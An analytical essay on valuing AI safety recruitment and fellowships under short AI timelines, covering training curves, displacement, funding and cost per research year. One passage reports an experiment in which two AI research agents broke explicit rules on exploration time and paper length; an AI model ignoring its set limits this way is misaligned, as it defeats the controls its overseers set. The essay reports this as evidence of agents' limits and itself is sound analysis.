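The 0.30 comes from Kyvik's 1989 study of tenured staff at Norwegian universities, in which the more productive half of the researchers produced almost 85% of the output. The other half therefore produced about 15%, or 0.30 of the average per person. The calculator assumes that newcomers are in this lower half. Its figure for the third and fourth years comes from the boundary between the halves, which it puts at about 0.65 to 0.70 of the average. It gives no source for the 0.80.

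Kyvik compared tenured researchers who had all finished their training, so the data don't measure the effect of training. The least productive may have had heavy teaching loads or lost interest in research, and their output is little evidence of how fast a beginner improves. The calculator's creator, a first-year university student, later corrected errors in two other inputs and now recommends that people enter their own numbers.

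The shape of the curve is still plausible, and an evaluator can test how much the results depend on it. If newcomers spend one year at 0.30 and then go straight to 0.80, Ruth adds 1.6 adjusted years with a four-year horizon, which is 59% of Daniel's 2.7. If they stay at 0.30 for all four years, she adds 0.6, or 50% of his 1.2. Her contribution stays between 50% and 70% of his on all three curves, but in absolute terms it is more than twice as large on the quick curve as on the slow one. A rough curve is therefore enough for a funder comparing Ruth with Daniel, but Ruth needs to know which curve applies to her if she is comparing research with some other use of her time.

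### How fast newcomers become useful

Bergal thinks most of the work her team funds still looks good on very short timelines, because people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, even some university students. She was replying to a reader who asked, in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, whether AI timelines were a reason to do research instead of recruiting others. She said timelines matter somewhat for programmes aimed at much younger people, such as high-school students. Another commenter added that some high-school students also do useful work in under a year.

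Bergal bases her view on what she has seen as a funder, and she sees more of the people who succeed than of those who drop out. "Useful" is also a low bar, and a newcomer producing 0.30 of the average in the first year would meet it, so her view and the calculator's curve could both be right.

The careers she collected fit either. Max Nadeau, then a student, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning bootcamp before he helped to teach it. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and he had a job offer by the time he graduated. Neel Nanda took longer, spending a year after university on three internships. He calls the first, on the theory of AI safety, "kind of useless impact wise", the second not particularly impactful, and the third a bit of a mess. The year still mattered to him because it convinced him that this was a real career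 in which he could learn real skills. He then joined Anthropic, where he had an excellent mentor and found a kind of research that suited him. His first year produced little directly but made the later ones possible, much as the curve would suggest.

One commenter on Bergal's post was far more pessimistic. They expected that perhaps half of the people who begin seriously studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability, because by the time they had learned to do what today's systems can do, the systems would have improved. The commenter expected top-expert-dominating AI in 2028 and would already give less priority to programmes for people at the earliest stages.

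To illustrate the effect on the calculation, suppose that AI's research ability, measured on the same scale as the training curve, rises by 0.2 a year, and that a person's work counts only in years when the person is better at research than the AI.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ruth, if she starts now | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ruth, if she starts in two years | | | 0.3 | 0.3 |

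If Ruth starts now, she is ahead of AI in the first and third years and adds 1.0, whereas if she waits, she is never ahead and adds nothing. Her earlier start is therefore worth as much as Daniel's whole career. The commenter's argument is a reason not to recruit complete beginners, but a reason for someone who could only just get ahead of AI to hurry. If AI's ability rose twice as fast, Ruth would be behind from the first year, and it would make no difference when she started. If half of all newcomers are in that position, the values of a typical earlier start and a typical additional researcher both halve.

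Some replies rejected the premise that a person has to be better than AI at research to be worth recruiting. According to one, very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research. On this view, most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the risk, and some comes from building tools that could help governments or companies coordinate. The person who defended this view also thought most current alignment work was useless, but said the same of most work in any field.

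The pessimist conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but said that people who can't contribute to research will still struggle to make progress because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them.

Another reply was that newcomers don't need five years of research experience, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge. It added that field-building attracts very able people, who will have been using the models to teach themselves. The pessimist agreed that five years weren't necessary, but expected that a researcher's job would soon be managing a group of AI agents, and that another AI agent could do that as well as a person with little background in AI safety.

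The disagreement is mostly about whether people stay useful after AI overtakes them at most research tasks. Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the example of radiologists in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. AI is very good at reading medical images, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and their employment has risen. Todd expects many jobs to follow this pattern, with AI first making each worker more productive and employment then declining as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Researchers who supervise AI systems might have a similar period of higher productivity, though it could be short.

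Todd also thinks people can move into operations, communications or policy roles in AI safety within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. Many of the skills carry over from other work. An accountant who joins a research organisation, for example, may be close to full output in the first month. With two years left, bringing the accountant's start forward by two years adds nearly two full years of work, compared with 0.6 of a year for a trainee researcher. On very short timelines, programmes that help experienced people start sooner in jobs they already know how to do therefore gain more time than programmes that train researchers.

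### How much AI research AI already does

The best public figures on the automation of AI research come from Anthropic, which estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude was at least an active collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

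Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including work logs and chat messages. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relied on its own model to judge how much that model does. A human panel might have given a different percentage, but any error in Claude's ratings would have to have changed a great deal in six months to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

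Even if the rise slowed to a third of that pace, Claude would lead about 60% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2028, around the time Ruth would have started without the fellowship.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts, looked at results instead of tasks. Its estimate of doubled progress covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret it.

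On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who waits for a company to announce that it has automated research may therefore find out late.

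AI is taking over some parts of the work faster than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction.

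This is bad news for researchers early in their training. Junior researchers have traditionally carried out experiments that someone else designed, and AI now does much of that work. Ruth is a software engineer, so she arrives with the skill that AI is taking over fastest and has yet to learn the judgement that makes AI more useful. AI tools may still shorten her training, as one of the replies to the pessimist suggested, by letting her run more experiments and learn from them sooner. But they seem to help experienced people most, so her output could rise quickly and still be a small fraction of an expert's.

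AI may also develop research judgement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark for reproducing research results in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

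Longer projects have gone less well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which two AI agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day. When they got negative feedback, they added caveats to their existing findings and carried on in unpromising directions. They also broke explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. Two agents are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But knowing when to abandon an idea is a large part of research, and for now the agents do it badly, so experienced people can still contribute there.

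To account for all this, the evaluator can give each calendar year a second multiplier for how much a person's work is worth given what AI can do by then. Unlike the training curve, which depends on how long Ruth has been in the field, this multiplier depends only on the date, so it is the same whether she started early or late. The table uses a four-year horizon and three invented patterns.

| Value of a person's work in years 1 to 4 | Added by Ruth | Added by Daniel | Ruth's share |
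|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 100% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 70% |
| Falling: 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Rising, then falling: 100%, 150%, 200%, 50% | 1.75 | 2.5 | 70% |

Steady automation raises the value of Ruth's earlier start as a share of Daniel's value, because the years in which she would have worked anyway lose the most value. It also cuts the absolute value of her earlier start by about 40%. If AI first makes people more productive, as it did with radiologists, her earlier start is worth more than it would be without AI, because she has finished her trainee years by the time work is most valuable. The third pattern assumes that AI helps trainees and experts in the same proportion. If the coding sessions are a good guide, trainees benefit less, and Ruth would gain even more from having two years of experience by then.

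An evaluator who uses this second multiplier should end the count at a later event than the automation of AI research, such as the point of no return. The multiplier already lowers the value of the years before automation, so ending the count at automation as well would discount for it twice.

### Whether to finish training first

The calculation should also subtract what a researcher loses by starting now. If Ruth's two years at the software firm would have let her skip one trainee year, she would produce 2.5 adjusted years over the six-year horizon by starting late, not 2.0, and the gain from starting early would fall from 1.6 to 1.1. A student who leaves a degree could lose more.

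Suppose instead that Ruth were two years from finishing a doctorate. If she leaves now, she follows the usual curve. If she finishes first, she starts in two years at 0.70, because the doctorate has replaced her trainee years, and after two more years she reaches 1.0 instead of 0.80. The figures for the doctorate are invented.

| Years until research stops counting | Start now | Finish the doctorate first |
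|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

After four years, finishing the doctorate first has left her 0.6 of an adjusted year behind where she would be if she had left. From then on she gains 0.2 a year, so she needs three more years to catch up, and the break-even horizon is seven years. If she has less time than that, she should leave. If the doctorate raised her eventual output only to 0.90, she would gain 0.1 a year and break even after ten years. If it replaced her trainee years without raising her eventual output, she would never catch up, because trainees in the field produce something while they learn. Training outside the field is worth a delay only if it makes someone better in the long run than they would have become on the job.

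The break-even horizon depends heavily on what she does in those two years, because a doctoral student whose thesis is partly about AI safety is already contributing. If her work during the doctorate were worth 0.15 of an adjusted year each year, she would be only 0.3 of an adjusted year behind after four years, and the break-even horizon would fall to five and a half years. If the whole thesis were on AI safety, she would hardly be delaying her entry into the field.

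A single typical date is misleading here too. The median of one, four and fifteen years is four, well below seven, which suggests that she should leave. But finishing first is worth 4.3 expected adjusted years, slightly more than the 4.1 from starting now. If the chance that AI arrives is the same every year, the two options are equal when that chance is about 17%. At Ord's forecast of around 4% to 6% a year, finishing first is better. At 50%, which is close to what Lifland and colleagues expect for 2027, starting now is worth about twice as much as finishing first.

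Her choice may not have to be permanent. Adam Kaufman, whose story Bergal also collected, took time off from university after his fellowship and has worked at Redwood Research since. Marius Hobbhahn had prepared for AI safety for years, with a master's degree in machine learning and most of a doctorate. That preparation may have helped him a great deal, but he paused the doctorate to join MATS and start Apollo Research. A student who can take leave loses little time if AI arrives soon and can go back if progress slows.

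Savings and job security are easier to replace than a degree. Hobbhahn says a personal grant removed his worries about whether the move was financially responsible. A commenter on Bergal's post proposed a kind of insurance for people who leave good jobs to start field-building projects. A funder would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to anyone who failed and could not find another decent job. The commenter expected most people to find work within months, so the funder would rarely pay the full $120,000 to $300,000. If researchers had similar insurance, Ruth would have little reason to stay at the firm to save money.

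Not everyone should start at once. In the interview, Todd sets out three scenarios, from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that people needn't all bet on the shortest one. He contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official, who has very different influence, and thinks each should weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. The training curve supports this, because the official can use existing authority now and may have left office in ten years, while the graduate has little to offer this year but will have much more later. Todd still recommends moving quickly by reading, taking a short course, talking to people at the organisations one wants to join, and producing a piece of work to show them, all within a few months. These steps take so little time that they make sense on almost any timeline.

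University groups have to decide how much to encourage students to do the same. A first-year student who has three years of a degree left and starts on the training curve only after finishing it adds 0.3 of an adjusted year if the horizon is four years and nothing if it is three. If the same student begins research alongside the degree, as Nadeau did, the first useful year could come before the end of the second year of study. A group that expects short timelines therefore does more by finding research for its members to do now than by persuading them to start after graduation.

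One former organiser of a university AI safety club regrets much of the time they spent starting it, because it left them less time to build skills. They suggest that organisers who could soon contribute directly should put their own careers first if their timelines shorten.

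## Counting effects on jobs, mentors and later recruits

The calculation so far leaves out how Ruth's start affects other people. She takes a place that another applicant may have wanted, a senior researcher spends time teaching her, and in a few years she may recruit others. These effects can cancel much of the value credited to her, or multiply it.

### If someone else would have had the place

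Suppose the fellowship has a fixed number of places, and the applicant Ruth displaced would have done research worth three quarters as much as hers. The field then gains only the remaining quarter, which over her two years is 2 × 0.25, or half a year of research. Daniel would also displace someone, for all six years of the hypothetical horizon, so he adds 1.5 years instead of six. Fixed places therefore cut the value of both recruits by three quarters, but Ruth's value is still 33% of Daniel's.

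The training curve doesn't add to the value of Ruth's earlier start here, because the person she displaced loses the experience she gains. If that person gets in two years later, the two have in effect swapped start dates, and the apparent gain of 1.6 adjusted years falls to 0.4.

The gap in value between a successful applicant and the person they displace depends on how ability varies among applicants. One published model of career changes into AI safety, which uses an invented senior software engineer as its example, compares two cases. In the first, applicants differ, but the best are not vastly better than the rest. The gap then equals, on average, the value of one average applicant, however many people apply. In the second, a few people are worth many times the average. The gap then widens as more people apply, because someone chosen over thousands of others is more likely to be one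 of those few.

MATS, for example, had roughly 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers in summer 2026. If it picked the best 120, then on the first assumption the person who just missed out would be worth about 2.9 times the average applicant and the average fellow about 3.9 times, so the average fellow would add only a quarter of what their work is worth. For the second assumption, suppose that each doubling of ability leaves a quarter as many people above the bar. The average fellow is then worth twice the person who just missed out, and adds half of what their work is worth. Both shares are probably too high, since MATS can't be sure of picking the best 120.

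The model also counts a cost to people who fail. Alice donates part of her salary and would stop donating while she looked for work. With the model's illustrative figures, the field gains from one more applicant only if the expected benefit is above $18,000 a year, but one more application costs Alice $690. In one version of the model that includes a few exceptional people, about 11,600 applicants would be best for the field, but 178,000 people would find it worth trying. A programme that encourages people to try sooner also brings forward the failed attempts.

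Some places would otherwise have stayed empty. If there is a 40% chance that Ruth's would have, she adds 2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or 1.1 years. The person she displaces may also carry on without a place. If they work independently and produce half of what they would have in the fellowship, Ruth adds 1.25 years even if the place was certain to be filled. The online career calculator that supplied the training curve counts 30% of a newcomer's output, which its creator calls a judgement call.

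Mentoring also takes time from the mentor's own research, but an earlier start mostly changes when that time is lost. Suppose a mentor loses a tenth of a year of research in each of a recruit's two trainee years. Over six years, Ruth would have needed the same help had she started later, so her gain stays at 1.6 adjusted years. Daniel would otherwise never have needed it, so his gain falls from 3.6 to 3.4. If only two years are left, Ruth would not otherwise have needed help until after the horizon, so both recruits' gains fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The mentor's lost time doesn't count if the place would otherwise have gone to another trainee, because the mentor would have spent the time anyway.

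### Why applications have grown faster than the field

Whether newcomers displace anyone depends on whether AI safety is short of places or short of people good enough to fill them. *AI safety undervalues founders* gives annual growth by a factor of 1.8 for applications to MATS and 1.25 for the number of working researchers. At those rates, the number of applications per working researcher triples in three years.

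A shortage of places would produce this, because one more capable person adds little when others are already queuing for a limited number of jobs. Kidd supports this reading, saying that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience, who can't find anything better. MATS Research also heard of larger organisations that had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal headcount limits.

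A shortage of qualified people would produce the same gap. As AI gets more attention, applications could multiply while the number of qualified applicants changes little, and the number of working researchers would grow only as fast as that smaller group. People also apply to several programmes, or to the same one repeatedly, so applications can grow faster than applicants. One review of hiring in the field, written in spring 2026, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet several of them still left places unfilled. Their organisers evidently thought they had run out of good candidates, though the reviewer suspects that hurried selection misses many promising ones.

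Both readings can be true because too few senior people are available to supervise. MATS Research found that organisations can't spare the time to train juniors, so they hire only people who need very little supervision. This leaves employers short of candidates even though there are too few places for capable beginners. The number of would-be mentors may be catching up. *AI safety undervalues founders* says that mentor applications are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, faster than the number of fellows. An earlier version of the post gave 1.5, which would have meant that mentors were falling further behind. It also isn't clear how many of the new applicants are experienced enough to mentor well.

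An evaluator can tell how much of a newcomer's work in a particular role is additional by asking what happened the last time someone turned the job down. If the employer hired the next person on the list within a week, the newcomer displaces someone nearly as good. If the job stayed open for six months, nearly all of the newcomer's work is additional for that long. The spring review found that heads of operations are especially hard to hire. It also found that filling such a post might let an organisation take on several more researchers, so starting sooner in one could create places for others.

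### Later recruits

Ord's argument that growth favours early labour applies to individuals as well as to movements, because someone who starts sooner can teach and recruit sooner. MATS Research made a related argument in 2023 in response to critics who said there were too few jobs for the people it trained. By then three of its alumni had started teams or organisations that would hire others.

Suppose each researcher, from their third year onwards, brings in one additional person every five years, and those people later do the same. This invented rate is generous, because on its own it would eventually make the field grow by about 17% a year, which is most of its actual growth rate.

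| Years until research stops counting | Added by Ruth alone | Added by Ruth and her recruits | Added by Daniel and his recruits | Ruth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 69% |
| 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 44% |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 19.7 | 34% |

Counting later recruits more than triples the value of Ruth's earlier start over ten years, but adds only a tenth over three. Even a tenth is too high, because newcomers produce little at first. In adjusted years, counting recruits raises the gain from 1.6 to 4.3 over ten years, but only from 1.0 to 1.06 over three. People with short timelines should therefore give very little weight to the claim that a recruit is worth several researchers because of the people they will recruit in turn.

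The table assumes that Ruth's recruits would never have entered the field without her. If each would have entered a year later anyway, her direct recruits add only 0.4 of a year over ten years. If places are fixed, her recruits displace others, just as she did. Growth has also been hard to predict. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a model fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, but the actual count was 620.

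Leong (2022) argued in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* that because movement-building is slow, the critical time for it comes well before the critical time for research, and might already have arrived. In Leong's example, a local AI safety group takes two years to develop good activities and two more to scale them up, then runs for five years. Its members need five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of useful work, for a total of nineteen years. A group founded when Leong wrote would have finished scaling up in 2026, and people who joined it then would become capable researchers in 2031.

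One commenter replied that if timelines were short, the critical time had already passed. With five years to go, he expected recruiting undergraduates not to matter at all. Another thought the deadline for persuading established researchers was much later, perhaps within the final five years. A third pointed out that many leading safety researchers had produced something useful almost at once, or after about a year. Someone also asked why a person worried about short timelines wouldn't move people from community-building into research. Leong accepted that the critical time might have passed, but said he was not confident in short timelines and that humanity's chances might lie mostly in longer ones.

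The replies are more convincing for a programme like Ruth's. Her fellowship already exists, so the four years of development and scaling are over, and she arrives with engineering skills. Only her own training remains from the nineteen-year chain, and that takes two to four years on the calculator's curve. Leong's argument is still a strong reason not to rely on a new student group if transformative AI might arrive before 2030.

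### If money stops being scarce

Some people in the field expect trained researchers to become more valuable soon because donors will have far more money than they can spend well. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company matches its employees' gifts of shares. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be more than seven times what Coefficient Giving's field-building team granted in 2025.

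In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, the blogger jefftk (2025) considered giving sooner for a similar reason. He imagined a charity that expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Another $100,000 would make up about 9% of this year's total but 1% of next year's. Because organisations take time to grow, he also expected the projects he cared about to lack the capacity to use all the money when it arrived, and thought donations now could help them prepare.

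The corresponding argument about people is that a researcher who has already finished training when the money comes can use it, and one who has just arrived can't. Suppose extra funding makes every year of research worth 50% more from the third year on. Over six years, Ruth's earlier start is worth 2.1 adjusted years instead of 1.6, and Daniel's career 5.1 instead of 3.6. The value of Ruth's earlier start falls slightly as a share of the value of Daniel's career, from 44% to 41%, because a larger share of his work comes after the money arrives.

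But this argument works only if Ruth's start adds to the number of people in training. If the number of places is fixed and she takes one from someone else, her start won't increase the number of trained researchers available when the money arrives. The argument therefore supports paying for extra training places now much more strongly than hurrying a particular person into an existing one.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, AsiaOne reports, and some of their donations will go to causes such as global health and animal welfare. A historian of philanthropy told the outlet that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Hardly any of this money will have paid for research if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2032, the people who start now could be running the teams it funds.

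Grantmakers may be scarcer than researchers. One estimate is that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. When Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team says its impact per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that good projects had gone unfunded for lack of people to assess them. Some field-builders already see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top tenth. If they are right, the extra money will do more good spent on a future grantmaker or founder than on Ruth.

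The money may also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that other large funders of AI safety are also heavily exposed to AI, so their money would shrink at the same time.

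Funding for AI safety has fallen suddenly before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, whose money came from a cryptocurrency exchange, greatly increased it. People left their jobs to start organisations, but within months the exchange had collapsed. Funding returned to its old level, with more people competing for it, and one observer guesses that perhaps hundreds had made decisions that were hard to reverse. A crash in AI shares would probably also mean slower progress and longer timelines, in which case Ruth would have lost little by waiting. Someone who starts early because of the expected money should therefore make sure they can return to their old career.

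### Recruits who go to work on AI capabilities

Some people who train in AI safety go on to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. In the 2024 alumni survey, one respondent (1.4%) reported doing this. MATS later listed three alumni in capabilities work, two of whom had answered too late for its statistics. In its longer-running career records, there are eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities.

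People disagree about how many safety researchers it takes to make up for one capabilities researcher. MATS Research argued in 2023 that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and most capabilities work, such as image generation, made little difference. In a later discussion, a member of MATS thought the figure was probably closer to a hundred, though ten was not unreasonable. With eight alumni working on safety for each one working on capabilities, any of these figures implies a large net benefit. Ignoring alumni who do neither, the programme would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

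A figure like ten could come from a rough calculation. If about 1,100 people work on AI safety, the field loses about three researcher-years for each day that transformative AI arrives sooner. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and that progress is proportional to their number. One more person working on capabilities for two years then brings AI forward by about 0.07 of a day, and the safety field loses about 0.2 of a researcher-year. Two years of safety work would add two researcher-years, about nine times as much. But this calculation includes only lost research time, not the time that governments and the public lose, and it assumes that every capabilities researcher is average.

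The critics doubt that the job titles capture the harm. One argued that some safety research belongs on the capabilities side of the ratio because it makes today's models easier to control, and so easier to sell, without helping with much more powerful ones. Another noted that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic owed something to earlier efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk. He thought that, counting those companies, field-building had probably done strong net harm so far. Defenders replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about the risks. They added that so many people now want to build AI for other reasons that a few more recruits speed it up far less than the early ones did. The second reply is more useful for judging a fellowship today because it doesn't depend on settling who caused what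 in the past.

Suppose that Ruth has a one in nine chance of ending up in capabilities, based on the MATS ratio, and that five to ten capabilities researchers do as much harm as one safety researcher does good. Her expected gain from starting earlier then falls from two years to about 1.7. Nearly all of the loss comes from safety research she might not do, and very little comes from harm. If one capabilities researcher did eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good, the expected gain would be zero for both Ruth and Daniel.

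MATS Research also argues in its defence that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway. Only 10% were undergraduates in 2023, and the typical fellow was studying for a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject. This is a good answer to the charge that MATS creates capabilities researchers who would otherwise have done something else, but it is incomplete for a programme that takes credit for getting people started sooner. If someone would have joined a capabilities team in two years and the fellowship gets them there now, the programme has added two years of capabilities work. An evaluator who counts the two years of safety research added by speeding up Ruth has to count those years too.

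## Working out the value of a whole recruitment programme

Suppose a fellowship brings ten people into AI safety research this year. Without it, two would never have entered the field, five would have entered two years later, and three would have entered this year anyway. These figures are invented. The calculation assumes at first that all ten stay until transformative AI arrives and that nobody else loses a place because of them.

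The naive count of the years the fellowship added includes every year that the ten people work. The corrected count includes the full horizon for each of the two additional researchers, two years for each of the five who started earlier because of the fellowship, and nothing for the other three.

| Horizon | Naive count (researcher-years) | Corrected count | From additional researchers | From earlier starts | Earlier starts' share |
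|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 63% |
| 5 years | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 years | 200 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

The naive count is four times the true figure with a twenty-year horizon, but less than twice the true figure with a three-year one. Counting only the two people who would never have entered the field without the fellowship captures 40 of the 50 years it added on the long horizon, but only 6 of the 16 it added on the short one.

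### Weighting the years

Over a five-year horizon, using the earlier training curve, someone who starts now produces 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.8 adjusted years, and someone who starts two years later produces 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3. An additional researcher therefore adds 2.8 adjusted years, and starting two years earlier adds 1.5. The fellowship adds 2 × 2.8 + 5 × 1.5 = 13.1 adjusted years in total.

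The Center for AI Safety uses a research discount rate of 20%, based on the fast growth of young research topics. Applying this rate multiplies the five years by 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 respectively. An additional researcher is then worth 1.67 years, and an earlier start is worth 1.04 years.

| Step, with a five-year horizon | Two who would never have come | Five who would have come two years later | Total | Earlier starts' share |
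|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected count | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| With the training curve | 5.6 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 57% |
| With the curve and a 20% discount rate | 3.35 | 5.21 | 8.6 | 61% |

The naive estimate of 50 falls to 8.6, and the largest part of the drop, from 50 to 20, comes from accounting for when people would have started anyway.

The figure of 8.6 depends on seven main inputs. The next table varies each one while holding the others fixed. The alternative values are all invented, though most fall within the range of opinion described in earlier sections.

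| Input | Value used | Less favourable value | Result | More favourable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on other applicants | nobody loses a place | each recruit displaces someone three quarters as good | 2.1 | | |
| Research discount rate | 20% | 30% | 6.9 | minus 20% | 19.7 |
| Horizon | 5 years | 2 years | 3.8 | 10 years | 10.5 |
| Would have come at the same time | 3 people | 6 people | 5.4 | nobody | 11.7 |
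| Years at trainee level (0.30) | 2, then 2 at 0.70 | 4 | 6.2 | 1 | 10.7 |
| Delay for those who would have come later | 2 years | 1 year | 6.3 | 3 years | 10.3 |
| Would never have come | 2 people | nobody | 7.3 | 4 people | 9.8 |

Displacement affects the programme's estimated value most, changing it by a factor of four, and organisers have hardly any data on it. The discount rate has the next largest effect, though mainly because some people think it should be negative.

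The bottom row may be surprising because, with five years left, the share of people who would never have come matters relatively little, yet most attempts to correct a headcount concentrate on it. Counting a person as someone who would have come two years later, rather than never, lowers the fellowship's value by only 0.6 weighted years. Counting them as someone who would have come at the same time lowers it by a further 1.04. An organiser with short timelines who can check only one thing about a participant should find out whether they were about to start anyway.

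Extending the horizon from ten years to twenty adds only 0.8 weighted years to the total, because the discount rate gives little weight to distant years. The horizon matters a great deal when it is short, and with one year left the whole fellowship adds 2.1 weighted years. An evaluator who doesn't know the date can average the totals for different horizons, weighting each by its probability. With the invented probabilities used earlier (a 30% chance of one year, 40% of four and 30% of fifteen), the fellowship adds an average of 7.0 weighted years.

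### The cost of each year gained

Suppose the fellowship costs $500,000. Dividing by the naive count gives $10,000 per researcher-year, and dividing by 8.6 gives about $58,000.

Neither figure includes the organisers' own time. Suppose two experienced researchers each give up a year to run the fellowship. On the training curve, each would have produced 0.8 of an adjusted year, and no discount applies because they would have done the work this year. The field gains 8.6 weighted years and loses 1.6, a net gain of 7.0 at about $72,000 per net year.

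The research the organisers give up should be weighted in the same way as the research the fellowship adds. With these weights, the loss offsets 19% of the gain, because the organisers give up early years of experienced work, while most of the years gained are either later or the work of trainees. In unweighted years the figure would be 10%, or two years lost for twenty gained. The loss would be larger if the organisers were unusually good researchers, and it would cancel the whole gain if each would have produced a bit more than five times as much as an ordinary experienced researcher.

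| Horizon | Weighted years added | After subtracting the organisers' research | Cost per net year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 years | 3.8 | 2.2 | $230,000 |
| 5 years | 8.6 | 7.0 | $72,000 |
| 20 years | 11.3 | 9.7 | $52,000 |

The cost per year gained rises steeply when less than about two years remain, because the organisers' lost research stays the same while the gain shrinks. It also rises steeply if recruits displace other people. With a five-year horizon and a displaced applicant who is three quarters as good as the recruit, the net gain is 0.5 years and the cost is more than $900,000 per year gained. Ignoring the organisers' time would put it at about $234,000.

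Someone also has to pay the researchers' salaries. The fellowship adds twenty unweighted researcher-years, so at an invented $150,000 a year the salaries come to $3 million, six times the cost of the fellowship. A funder who expects to pay them would be buying seven weighted years for $3.5 million, or about $500,000 each. Hiring an experienced researcher directly would cost $187,500 per weighted year, provided the funder could find one who would not otherwise be working on AI safety. Field-building looks cheap mostly when other funders are ready to pay the researchers it produces, or when no experienced researchers are available to hire.

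### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the most detailed models of this kind. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, which *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines as a year of research labour (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) that meets six conditions:

- A research scientist does the work.
- The scientist has average ability for the machine-learning research community.
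- The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI models being fooled by inputs designed to mislead them.
- The scientist is at peak productivity.
- The work happens now.
- The scientist stays in the AI profession.

A year that differs in any of these respects is worth more or less than one QARY. In the models, a professor is worth ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student is worth a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model, counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness.

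To get a person's total, the models multiply the factors together for each moment of the next sixty years and add up the results. The benefit is the total for what the person would do with the programme minus the total for what they would do without it.

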